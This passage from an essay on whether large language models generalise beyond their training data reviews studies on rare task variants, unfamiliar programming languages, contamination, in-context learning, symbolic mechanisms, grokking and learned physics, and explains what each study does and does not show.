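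This answers the objection about size better than the one about data. The small models were trained only on these puzzles, so little in their training would have taught them the general habit of following instructions in any order. An LLM's training text contains many kinds of instructions. Fine-tuning an LLM on a narrow set of puzzles may also teach it a narrow rule that it wouldn't otherwise have used. The researchers acknowledge that their letters may not capture the variety of natural language. They call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, which fits their own models well, but extending that description to LLMs in general goes well beyond their evidence.

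### Common and rare versions of a task

Researchers can't choose a commercial LLM's training data, but they can choose tasks that differ in how often they appear online. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They predicted that models trained to predict internet text would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, even when the rare tasks were no more complicated.

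One of their tasks was decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter of a message moves the same number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, often used in online forums to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. The prompt named the shift and gave an example. Anyone who understands the method can use it with any shift, but GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% on all the others.

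Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. With a shift of 13, it correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Less common version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | Use first letters | 76% | Use second letters | 3% |
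| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin (add *-ay*) | 39% | An invented version (add *-uv*) | 13% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples are common online. The two kinds of sorting help test whether frequency explains the differences in accuracy. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4's accuracy was 48 points higher for alphabetical order. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and its accuracy at sorting numbers hardly differed between them. If sorting backwards were simply harder, GPT-4 should also have been less accurate at sorting numbers in descending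 order.

A model's accuracy can drop a lot and still be far better than guessing. One of the lists had 13 words, which can be arranged in more than 6 billion orders, so a model that reverses 32% of such lists exactly has clearly learned something about reversing. On the rare ciphers and second-letter words, though, GPT-4 almost never succeeded.

#### When a likely answer beats the right one

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. Their reasoning uses Bayes's theorem:

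P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

One encoded sentence contained the made-up name "Annathon", which GPT-4 decoded as "Annabeth". Suppose the model's imperfect decoding makes the encoded letters 100 times more probable if the name is Annathon than if it is Annabeth. If Annabeth is 1,000 times more common in text, it is still the more probable answer by 10 to 1. A model that could decode the cipher perfectly would give the letters zero probability under the wrong name, however common that name was.

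The results agreed with this. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences encoded with a shift of 13, but only 13% of scrambled nonsense sentences. When it reversed the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. The task is the same in both cases, so a model can lose accuracy on unusual content even when it knows the rule.

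McCoy and colleagues claim that such tasks are harder for LLMs, not that LLMs can't do them. They mostly used simple prompts and knew that asking for intermediate steps can greatly raise accuracy. Their results are therefore good evidence for the moderate version of the critics' argument, but their experiments weren't designed to test the strong version.

### One sum in two number systems

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a rule in each of eleven kinds of task. They asked language models for the output of programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They also asked for sums in base 9, whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places, and how to play chords on a guitar with altered tuning.

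The sum 57 + 26 is 83 in base 10 and 84 in base 9. The method is the same in both: we add the right column, carry, and then add the left. In the right column, 7 + 6 is thirteen. In base 10 that is one ten and three ones, so we write 3 and carry 1. In base 9 it is one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1. The left column is then 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 in either base. A model that has mostly stored the results of base-10 sums will tend to answer 83 even when asked for the sum in base 9.

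A model might also answer 83 because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. To check, the researchers asked the models easier questions under the same rule, such as which number follows 58 (60 in base 9). A model that gets this right but the sum wrong has understood the rule at least superficially but can't apply it reliably.

GPT-4 did consistently and substantially worse on the altered tasks, even when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, but the models still did better than chance on most tasks. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that worked only under the usual rules. A model with a fully general method of addition should do about equally well in base 9 and base 10, so this conclusion doesn't depend on base 9 being absent from the training data, and Wu and colleagues didn't claim that it was.

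One problem with this argument is that two versions of a task can use the same method but take different amounts of work. People who grew up with base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9. The drop in performance is evidence that the models' skill depends on practice, but it isn't evidence that they have no general skill.

### Shuffled alphabets

A similar dispute concerns analogies between strings of letters. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, the natural way to change *i j k l* is to *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that LLMs could solve a wide range of such problems without examples, and took this as a sign of a general ability to reason by analogy.

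The problem becomes less familiar if we invent an alphabet that runs *d k x p m a t r*. If *d k x p* changes to *d k x m*, then *x p m a* should change to *x p m t*. The rule is still "replace the last letter with its successor", but a model can't rely on the usual alphabetical order, which is common in its training data.

*Response: Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023) tested GPT-3 and people on problems with an artificial alphabet and with larger steps between letters. People were included to check that the problems were reasonable, not to compare their performance with GPT-3's. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that critics had misunderstood some of their original materials, and presented evidence that language models can also generalise to shuffled alphabets.

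Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared people with three generations of GPT models on analogy problems that used shuffled alphabets or alphabets made of symbols. They used comprehension checks, an idea from Wu and colleagues, to test whether the models understood the new order. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed high with the new alphabets, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply.

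Webb and colleagues defend the claim that models can solve these problems, and their critics show that models solve the versions with new alphabets less reliably than the originals. Both can be true, and together they count against the strong version of the argument and support the moderate one. The comparison with people is still a problem for defenders, because it shows that the new alphabets don't make the problem much harder for someone who understands the general idea.

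### Changing the numbers in a word problem

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, makes smaller changes. It varies the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, or adds a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues cite it as evidence that irrelevant changes can substantially reduce accuracy.

Suppose Mia picks 12 apples on Monday and 9 on Tuesday, and the question is how many she has. An altered version of the problem adds that 5 of Tuesday's apples were smaller than usual. The answer is still 21, but a model that has learned to use every number in a school problem may subtract 5 and answer 16.

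A small drop in score after changing the numbers in the problems may mean very little. If a model gets 90% of such problems right on average, its score on sets of 100 will typically vary by about 3 points from chance alone, and new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. A large drop after adding the sentence about small apples may partly reflect a reasonable guess about what the question meant. That sentence is misleading as well as new, because people who write school problems rarely include a number for no reason, and a pupil might also wonder whether the small apples were meant to count.

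### What changed with a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was an early *reasoning model*, an LLM trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on some of their earlier tasks.

o1 did much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks. When forming a word from the second letters of a list of words, GPT-4 scored 3% and o1 scored 99.9%, close to its 100% on first letters. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks. But a test can't show which version is harder for a model that gets almost everything right, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder.

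Once every word in the sorting lists began with *i*, so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers with less likely sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Across the cipher test, its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely sentences to 92% on the most likely.

In its hidden chain of thought, o1 also used far more tokens to decode the rare cipher than the common one, and far more to use second letters than first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same. A rare task can therefore take a model more work without lowering its accuracy, and a test that records only final answers won't show this.

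McCoy and colleagues think o1 remained sensitive to probability because it probably also had a great deal of next-word training. We can't infer from a 2024 model how large the effect is in 2026 models. But o1 shows that models can improve well beyond a near-zero score on a rare task, like GPT-4's on second letters, within about a year and a half.

### Rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) apply the same idea to programming. They wrote 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked five leading models to solve them in five programming languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has only eight commands, such as moving along a row of memory cells or adding 1 to a cell. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can move through in any direction. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and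 Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. Unlambda builds everything from a few simple functions.

In principle, each of these languages can express any program that Python can. But the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. Companies also have little reason to train models on languages with no commercial use.

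The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, with full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any language, and every solved problem was among the 20 easiest. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Showing the model its error messages and letting it revise its program up to five times helped somewhat more.

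Rarity, as measured by project counts, doesn't explain these results well. Whitespace had 125 projects and Befunge-98 only 86, yet no model solved any Whitespace problems, and models did best on Befunge-98. Brainfuck was more than twenty times as common as Befunge-98, but models did worse on it. These languages were also designed to be difficult. Someone who knows the rules of Brainfuck will still find it hard to sort a list in it, whereas a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 13. So the gap between Python and Brainfuck reflects both unfamiliarity and ordinary difficulty.

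#### The same problems with tools

Three months later, the best models had closed most of the gap. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six models on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. This time the models could edit files, run programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved 11%.

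GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, so we can compare its results on Brainfuck under four sets of conditions:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2.5% |
| Revise its answer up to five times after seeing errors | 6.2% |
| Edit files and test freely, but write all Brainfuck code directly | 36% |
| The same, and write other programs that produce Brainfuck code | 98.8% |

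The last row depends on a strategy that Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The strongest models often wrote a Python program whose output was a Brainfuck program. On one problem, Claude Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the model could name memory cells and reuse code, so it didn't have to keep track of everything in a long string of symbols. The models did this without being told to, and it worked nearly as well when they had to use JavaScript.

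The models turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Solving the problems directly in Brainfuck would have been strong evidence that they generalise to unfamiliar languages. Arguably they were still working mostly in Python, and the fall to 36% without this strategy supports that. But they had to find the strategy, learn how Brainfuck behaved from the documentation and their own failed runs, and write a correct translation. Unless we count Brainfuck as familiar, this is hard to reconcile with Chollet and Watson's claim that a model fails on novel problems however simple they are.

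The training data may include some material in these languages. The researchers can't inspect the training data of closed models, so they claim only that the languages are much rarer than the usual ones, not that they were outside the distribution.

The software around the model was necessary for these results but can't explain them alone. With the same software, Claude Haiku solved 5% of the Brainfuck problems and Claude Opus solved 80%. Giving weaker models written advice to use the winning strategy made almost no difference. Giving them a small library of working Python code for building Brainfuck programs, with no solved problems in it, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64 out of 80 and a small version of GPT-5.4 from 5 to 53. Haiku went only from 4 to 7. Knowing the right strategy was evidently not enough for the weaker models, because they couldn't build the tools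 it required.

In the first study, GPT-5.4 failed every Whitespace problem under all five prompting methods, and Sharma and Chopra took this as a sign that the language was too scarce in its training data. In the second study, the same model solved all 80. The first result accurately measured what the model did in one or a few attempts, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do with time and a way to check its work.

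### Problems that nobody had published

*Contamination* means that a model's training data include a test's questions, or close copies of them. It can make a model look better at unfamiliar problems than it is. Researchers can avoid this by writing new problems. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems like those in the widely used GSM8k. According to Sharma and Chopra, some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k.

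A gap of that size suggests that some models had partly memorised the old questions, but that memorising wasn't the main source of their success. A model that only repeated old answers would have got almost none of the new questions right.

Any fixed set of new problems stops being new once a later model trains on a more recent copy of the internet. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, regularly adds problems so that testers can use ones published after a particular model's training ended.

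But a new problem isn't necessarily an unfamiliar one. A programming puzzle published this morning may need the same methods as thousands of older puzzles, just as a new photograph of an upright lorry can come from the same distribution as the old ones. Sharma and colleagues report that on the sixth edition of LiveCodeBench, which has new problems in familiar languages, Kimi K2.5 scored 83.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.7%. On old-fashioned problems in the rare languages, the same models scored 11.3% and 86.9%. New problems are therefore a good defence against contamination but a weak test of performance after a distribution shift.

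Even research problems listed as unsolved, whose answers shouldn't exist anywhere, can already have published solutions. Sharma and Chopra cite a January 2026 study in which Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. They addressed 13, of which eight already had published solutions. The solutions to the other five seemed to be new, and Gemini had found them autonomously.

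If those five are new, they are evidence of the same kind as the Riemann proof, and they may also consist of familiar steps. The other eight show how hard it is to be sure a solution is new, because even experts who keep a list of unsolved problems can miss a published solution that an LLM may have read.

### A little worse, or no better than guessing?

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found two kinds of accuracy loss in the same model. One is a partial loss, such as a fall from 96% to 86%, and the other is a fall from 96% to 50%, which leaves the model no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

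One study fine-tuned two families of openly available LLMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the experiment, the models learned from 128 examples in a collection called SNLI and were then tested on seven other collections. These included sentences from science questions (SciTail), examples chosen to expose superficial shortcuts (HANS), and examples people had written to fool earlier models (ANLI). Guessing gives 50% on every test.

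| Test | OPT (30 billion weights) | OLMo 2 (32 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, used in training | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

We would have concluded that OPT generalises well if we had tested it only on MNLI, and that it doesn't generalise at all if we had tested it only on PAWS. We also can't say which model is more robust overall, because OPT was 16 points better on SciTail and OLMo 2 was 20 points better on PAWS. Both models did worse on every unfamiliar test than on the familiar one, as the moderate version of the argument predicts, but their scores on the familiar test did not predict where performance would collapse.

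The researchers also asked whether a model that improves on one unfamiliar test tends to improve on another. A model usually improves on many tests at once during training because it is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, they took the difference between a model's score on each test and the score predicted from its accuracy on familiar examples, as with effective robustness in the image experiments. They calculated these differences at many points during training and measured how they correlated between each pair of tests.

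They found no general pattern. The correlation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others. Even for the same pair, it could be positive in one model and negative in another, and larger models weren't more consistent. A result on one shifted test is therefore not enough to show whether a model generalises.

The study covers a single kind of task and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so its numbers may not carry over to them. The researchers were also unsure whether the models had seen the test questions before fine-tuning, and their checks were mostly inconclusive. OLMo 2's training data are public, but searching such a huge collection for the questions was harder than they expected.

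## Do language models learn general procedures or only patterns in their data?

A model that adds correctly may be recalling sums from its training data or carrying out a method of addition, and we often can't tell which from its score. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal computations, or trained small models on data they control completely.

In BLOG@CACM's *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, Walid Saba bases the strong version of the critics' argument on a claim about how neural networks work. He compares the memory of a network that has learned arithmetic from examples to a fuzzy lookup table. To evaluate 3 × (5 + 2), he says, the network finds the most similar training example and bases its answer on that. Saba concludes that neural networks can't reason with variables, the placeholders that let a rule apply to anything, and that they can't make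 meaningful predictions about out-of-distribution data. He gives a few failed prompts as examples, but his conclusion that networks can never do these things rests on his claim about how they work. Experiments can test that claim, because finding something like a variable inside even one trained network would count against it.

### Learning a new function from the prompt

In-context learning is the ability people most often cite as setting LLMs apart from earlier systems. The model performs a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", an LLM can continue with "dog". But its training data includes plenty of French, so it may only be using the examples to identify a familiar task.

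Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer on numbers instead of text. For each prompt, they picked a random linear function

f(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₂₀x₂₀

and listed several inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input. The model had to predict the new output. With only two coefficients, this is easy to do by hand. If f(1, 0) = 3 and f(0, 1) = −1, then f(2, 5) = 2 × 3 + 5 × (−1) = 1. With 20 coefficients, it generally takes 20 examples to determine the function.

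The best method for this problem is least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1, least squares reaches an error of 0 after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorised functions can't explain this. The model saw 32 million functions in training, but using the closest one for each test would give an error of about 0.2. The researchers also trained a model on only 10,000 different functions. Using the closest of those would give an error of about 0.5, yet this model did nearly as well as the original, so it must have been calculating an answer from the examples in the prompt.

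The method also worked on some prompts unlike those in training. In one test, each of the 20 input values kept the same sign in every example, so the new input almost always came from a region without examples. The error after 40 examples was only 0.004. Tripling the coefficients raised it to 0.03, but tripling the input values raised it to 0.58. Neither change would affect true least squares, so the model had learned something close to least squares that worked only for inputs of roughly the usual size.

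Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, used a transformer of the same size to find out what happens with kinds of function that are absent from training. They trained one model on a mixture of straight lines and waves. Given examples from either kind, it worked out which kind it was dealing with and predicted well. They then added a line and a wave together, as in

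h(x) = ½(2x) + ½cos(2πx)

The model made reasonable predictions when either the line or the wave dominated, but erratic ones when both contributed substantially. It had learned to select one of the two kinds of function, but not to combine them.

The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and fewer than one in ten million had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model did well on rare frequencies but failed on the most extreme ones. A model trained on linear functions with only two nonzero coefficients also did badly when all 20 were nonzero, although least squares can handle both.

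Training on one kind of function can sometimes help a model learn another. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on functions computed by small neural networks, and it could also learn linear functions from examples in its prompt, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. In-context learning can therefore be a calculation that works for functions the model has never seen, but the training data strongly affect which functions it works for.

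### A pattern that works with any syllable

In 1999, Marcus and colleagues reported an experiment with seven-month-old infants that became a standard example in the debate over rules. For about two minutes, the infants heard three-syllable sequences with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". They then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Nearly all of them paid attention for longer when the pattern differed from the one they had heard before. They couldn't have detected the difference from the individual syllables, because those were all new.

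Marcus and colleagues concluded that the infants had learned a rule with variables, where A and B can stand for any syllable. The standard networks of the time failed the test because each new syllable used connections that training hadn't adjusted. Marcus's even-number network couldn't copy a final 1 for much the same reason.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, an open LLM with 70 billion weights, on a text version of this task. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made from random English tokens. For instance, after "lamp cloud lamp", "river seven river" and "green horse", the correct continuation is "green". The model got 95% right. Since the tokens were random, it couldn't have relied on which words usually go together.

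The researchers then looked for the mechanism among the model's *attention heads*. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, each performing its own attention operation. Heads in the early layers compared the tokens within each example and detected whether the last one repeated the A or the B. Heads in the middle layers used this to predict that an A should come next. Heads in the later layers then found "green", the token playing the role of A in the unfinished example.

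To check that the early heads represented roles, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of sequences such as "lamp cloud lamp" (ABA) and "cloud lamp lamp" (ABB). Both end in "lamp", but it plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. They ran the model on an ABA prompt and replaced the heads' outputs at the final "lamp" with those from the matching ABB prompt. This shifted the model towards the ABB answer. If the heads had registered only the word "lamp", the swap would have made no difference.

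The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero as the researchers disabled the most important heads. When they instead disabled the least relevant heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect. They used only 20 prompts for each analysis and studied a single simple task, but the results are direct evidence against Saba's claim that neural networks can't handle variables.

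The roles weren't perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why the content of a problem can affect a model's reasoning. It could also be part of the reason GPT-4, in tests by McCoy and colleagues, was worse at reversing a list of words when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence.

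### When does a network learn the rule?

To find out why these heads develop, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models much smaller than Llama from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. Retraining Llama itself on dozens of different internet-scale datasets isn't feasible. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two tokens of another, and the model had to predict its third token.

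Their main test changes the rule inside the model while leaving the prompt alone:

1. They ran the model on 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, and recorded its internal numbers at the third token, where the two patterns differ.
2. They averaged these numbers for each rule. Since the tokens were the same, the difference between the two averages should reflect only the rule.
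3. They gave the model a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its internal numbers at the third token in every layer, and added the ABB average.
4. They checked whether the model now gave the ABB answer.

For the prompt "lamp cloud lamp green horse", the answer should change from "green" to "horse". The *flip rate* is the percentage of test prompts where the answer changes this way. It should be high if the model represents the rule the same way for all tokens, and low if it relies on the particular tokens.

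| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens that play only one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The models trained on 200 examples had only memorised them and failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate isn't surprising. But the models in the second row all got nearly every new prompt of the usual kind right, even those with a flip rate near zero.

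A shortcut makes this possible. Suppose "lamp" and "green" always appear as A in training, while "cloud" and "horse" always appear as B. The model can then recognise the rule from the third token alone. If that token is "lamp", the rule must be ABA, and the model can identify it without checking whether "lamp" also came first. On the reversed prompt "cloud lamp cloud horse green", the third token is "cloud", so the shortcut indicates ABB and gives the answer "green" instead of the correct answer, "horse".

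Li and Webb tested models on reversed prompts like this one. Models that had seen each token in only one role failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but succeeded with a much larger one. Perhaps it is easier to learn to compare two tokens than to learn the separate roles of thousands.

When every token has only one role in training, the reversed prompts put tokens in positions they have never occupied, much like the final 1 in Marcus's even-number test. But Li and Webb's models, unlike the networks in Marcus's test, use the same learned code for a token wherever it appears.

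They also tested whether learning the rule depended on the transformer's design. They removed several of its features, such as the shared weights across positions, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. They then trained a plain *multilayer perceptron*, a network without attention that processes the whole prompt at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Researchers were using multilayer perceptrons long before LLMs, so this ability to learn a rule isn't unique to LLMs.

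Another task gave similar results. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model has to answer "tall", which requires linking each name to the word after it. (The experiments used arbitrary tokens.) The researchers again altered the model's internal numbers to make it answer with the other person's attribute. This worked on every prompt when tokens could appear as either names or attributes, but on only 44% of prompts when each token always had the same role.

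Some of Li and Webb's networks learned a general rule and others learned a shortcut, even when they had the same design and training method. In these experiments, which one a network learned depended largely on how diverse the data was.

### From memorised answers to an algorithm

Li and Webb's models with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens eventually developed the general mechanism if training continued long after they had mastered the task. This resembles *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic results. The networks soon memorized the training entries but did badly on the rest of the table. After far more training on the same entries, the networks suddenly began to get the rest right.

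In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed inside one such network, a small transformer that did addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, and 150 − 113 leaves 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network had learned to represent each number as a position on several circles. On a circle where each step of 1 is k/113 of a full turn, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the network could do with a standard identity:

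cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It scored each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct. With k = 1, the answer 38 in the example above scores 0.998, almost as high as 37. With k = 40, it scores −0.61. Adding the scores from a few different circles gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others.

Saba's lookup table couldn't do this, because the most similar training example to 100 + 50 might be 100 + 51, which has a different answer. The network began to develop the circular method well before its test accuracy jumped. Training included a small penalty on large weights, which gradually removed the memorised answers once the general method could replace them.

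This is good evidence that gradient descent can replace memorised answers with an algorithm, but the algorithm covers a narrow range of inputs. The test pairs came from the same table as the training pairs, and the network saw each of the 113 numbers in training.

### New combinations of familiar commands

Language depends heavily on combining familiar parts in new ways, which researchers call *compositional generalisation*. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced a test of it called SCAN, in which a network translates simple commands into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "run and walk" becomes RUN WALK.

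They trained *recurrent networks*, which read a sequence one item at a time and were the standard design for language before transformers. When they chose the training commands at random, the networks translated more than 99% of the remaining ones correctly. In a harder test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own but used the other verbs in many combinations. The networks got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right, although someone who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can easily work out "jump twice".

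In training, the command "jump" always had the output JUMP, so the networks could fit the data without treating it as a verb like "walk". This resembles Li and Webb's experiment with tokens that played only one role.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni greatly improved the result by changing the training. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks in which words changed meaning, so "jump" might stand for one action in one task and a different action in the next. The prompt included examples that showed the current meanings. The model couldn't do well by storing a fixed meaning for each word, so it had to learn to combine meanings from the prompt. After this training, its error rate on the "jump" test was below 1%.

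The improvement was partial, because the model still failed when a command required a longer sequence of actions than any in training. The researchers also designed the training tasks specifically to reward combining familiar words. So the result is good evidence that a standard network can learn this skill, but it doesn't show how much of the skill an LLM learns from ordinary text.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

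A model can also predict very well without learning the principle behind its data. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same law applies to falling apples.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the correct forces as examples, its predictions were poor.

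In a larger version of the test, the researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's predicted forces. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The search produced a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One said that the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. When the researchers ran the same search on a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law.

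This comparison somewhat favors the second model. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit if the planet is much lighter than its sun, so the positions gave the transformer little information about that mass. This might explain some of the transformer's errors, but it less easily explains formulas that leave out distance.

The researchers found something similar in models trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the earlier moves. The predicted moves were usually legal. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training had rewarded the model for predicting moves, which doesn't always require knowing the whole board.

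#### How a shorter memory helped

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the orbit model hadn't learned Newton's law partly because of how it represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated random codes, so the model had to learn from the data that they were close together, and it learned this only roughly. A planet's circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in the model's internal map, and without accurate distances the model couldn't calculate the force.

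Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the training data to make small errors less likely to build up. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It developed a representation of the force only when they limited its attention to the most recent positions.

A short calculation shows why this limit could help. Over a small time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

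next position = 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a planet on a circular orbit with a radius of 1, in units where GM = 1 and M is the sun's mass. It moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun at (0, 0) with an acceleration of 1, which moves it by 0.2² = 0.04 to (0.980, 0.199). This is the correct next point on the circle, to three decimal places.

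A model that can look back over many past positions can take Kepler's approach, fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve. Two positions are too few to fit the ellipse, but they are enough to calculate the next position from gravity, as in Newton's approach. Shortening the model's memory therefore makes Kepler's approach much harder to use without ruling out Newton's.

Liu and colleagues conclude that simple choices in a model's design determine what it learns, whereas Li and Webb emphasise the data. The two results are compatible. In the ABA task, more diverse data made the shortcut less useful. But ellipses and Newton's law predict the same path for a single planet around a fixed sun, so more orbits of this kind wouldn't lead a model to learn one rather than the other. That requires a suitable inductive bias or different data, such as the orbits of planets heavy enough to disturb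 each other.

Critics can still reasonably object that Liu and colleagues tried a shorter memory because they knew that Newton's law needs only the last two positions. Scientists looking for an unknown law might not know which limits to try. But shortening the memory is far more general than putting the law of gravity into the model by hand.

#### Did large language models do better?

Vafa and colleagues also tested commercial LLMs. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, they put the orbital data in prompts to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models predicted the orbits accurately, but the forces they gave didn't follow Newton's law, although it must have appeared many times in their training data.

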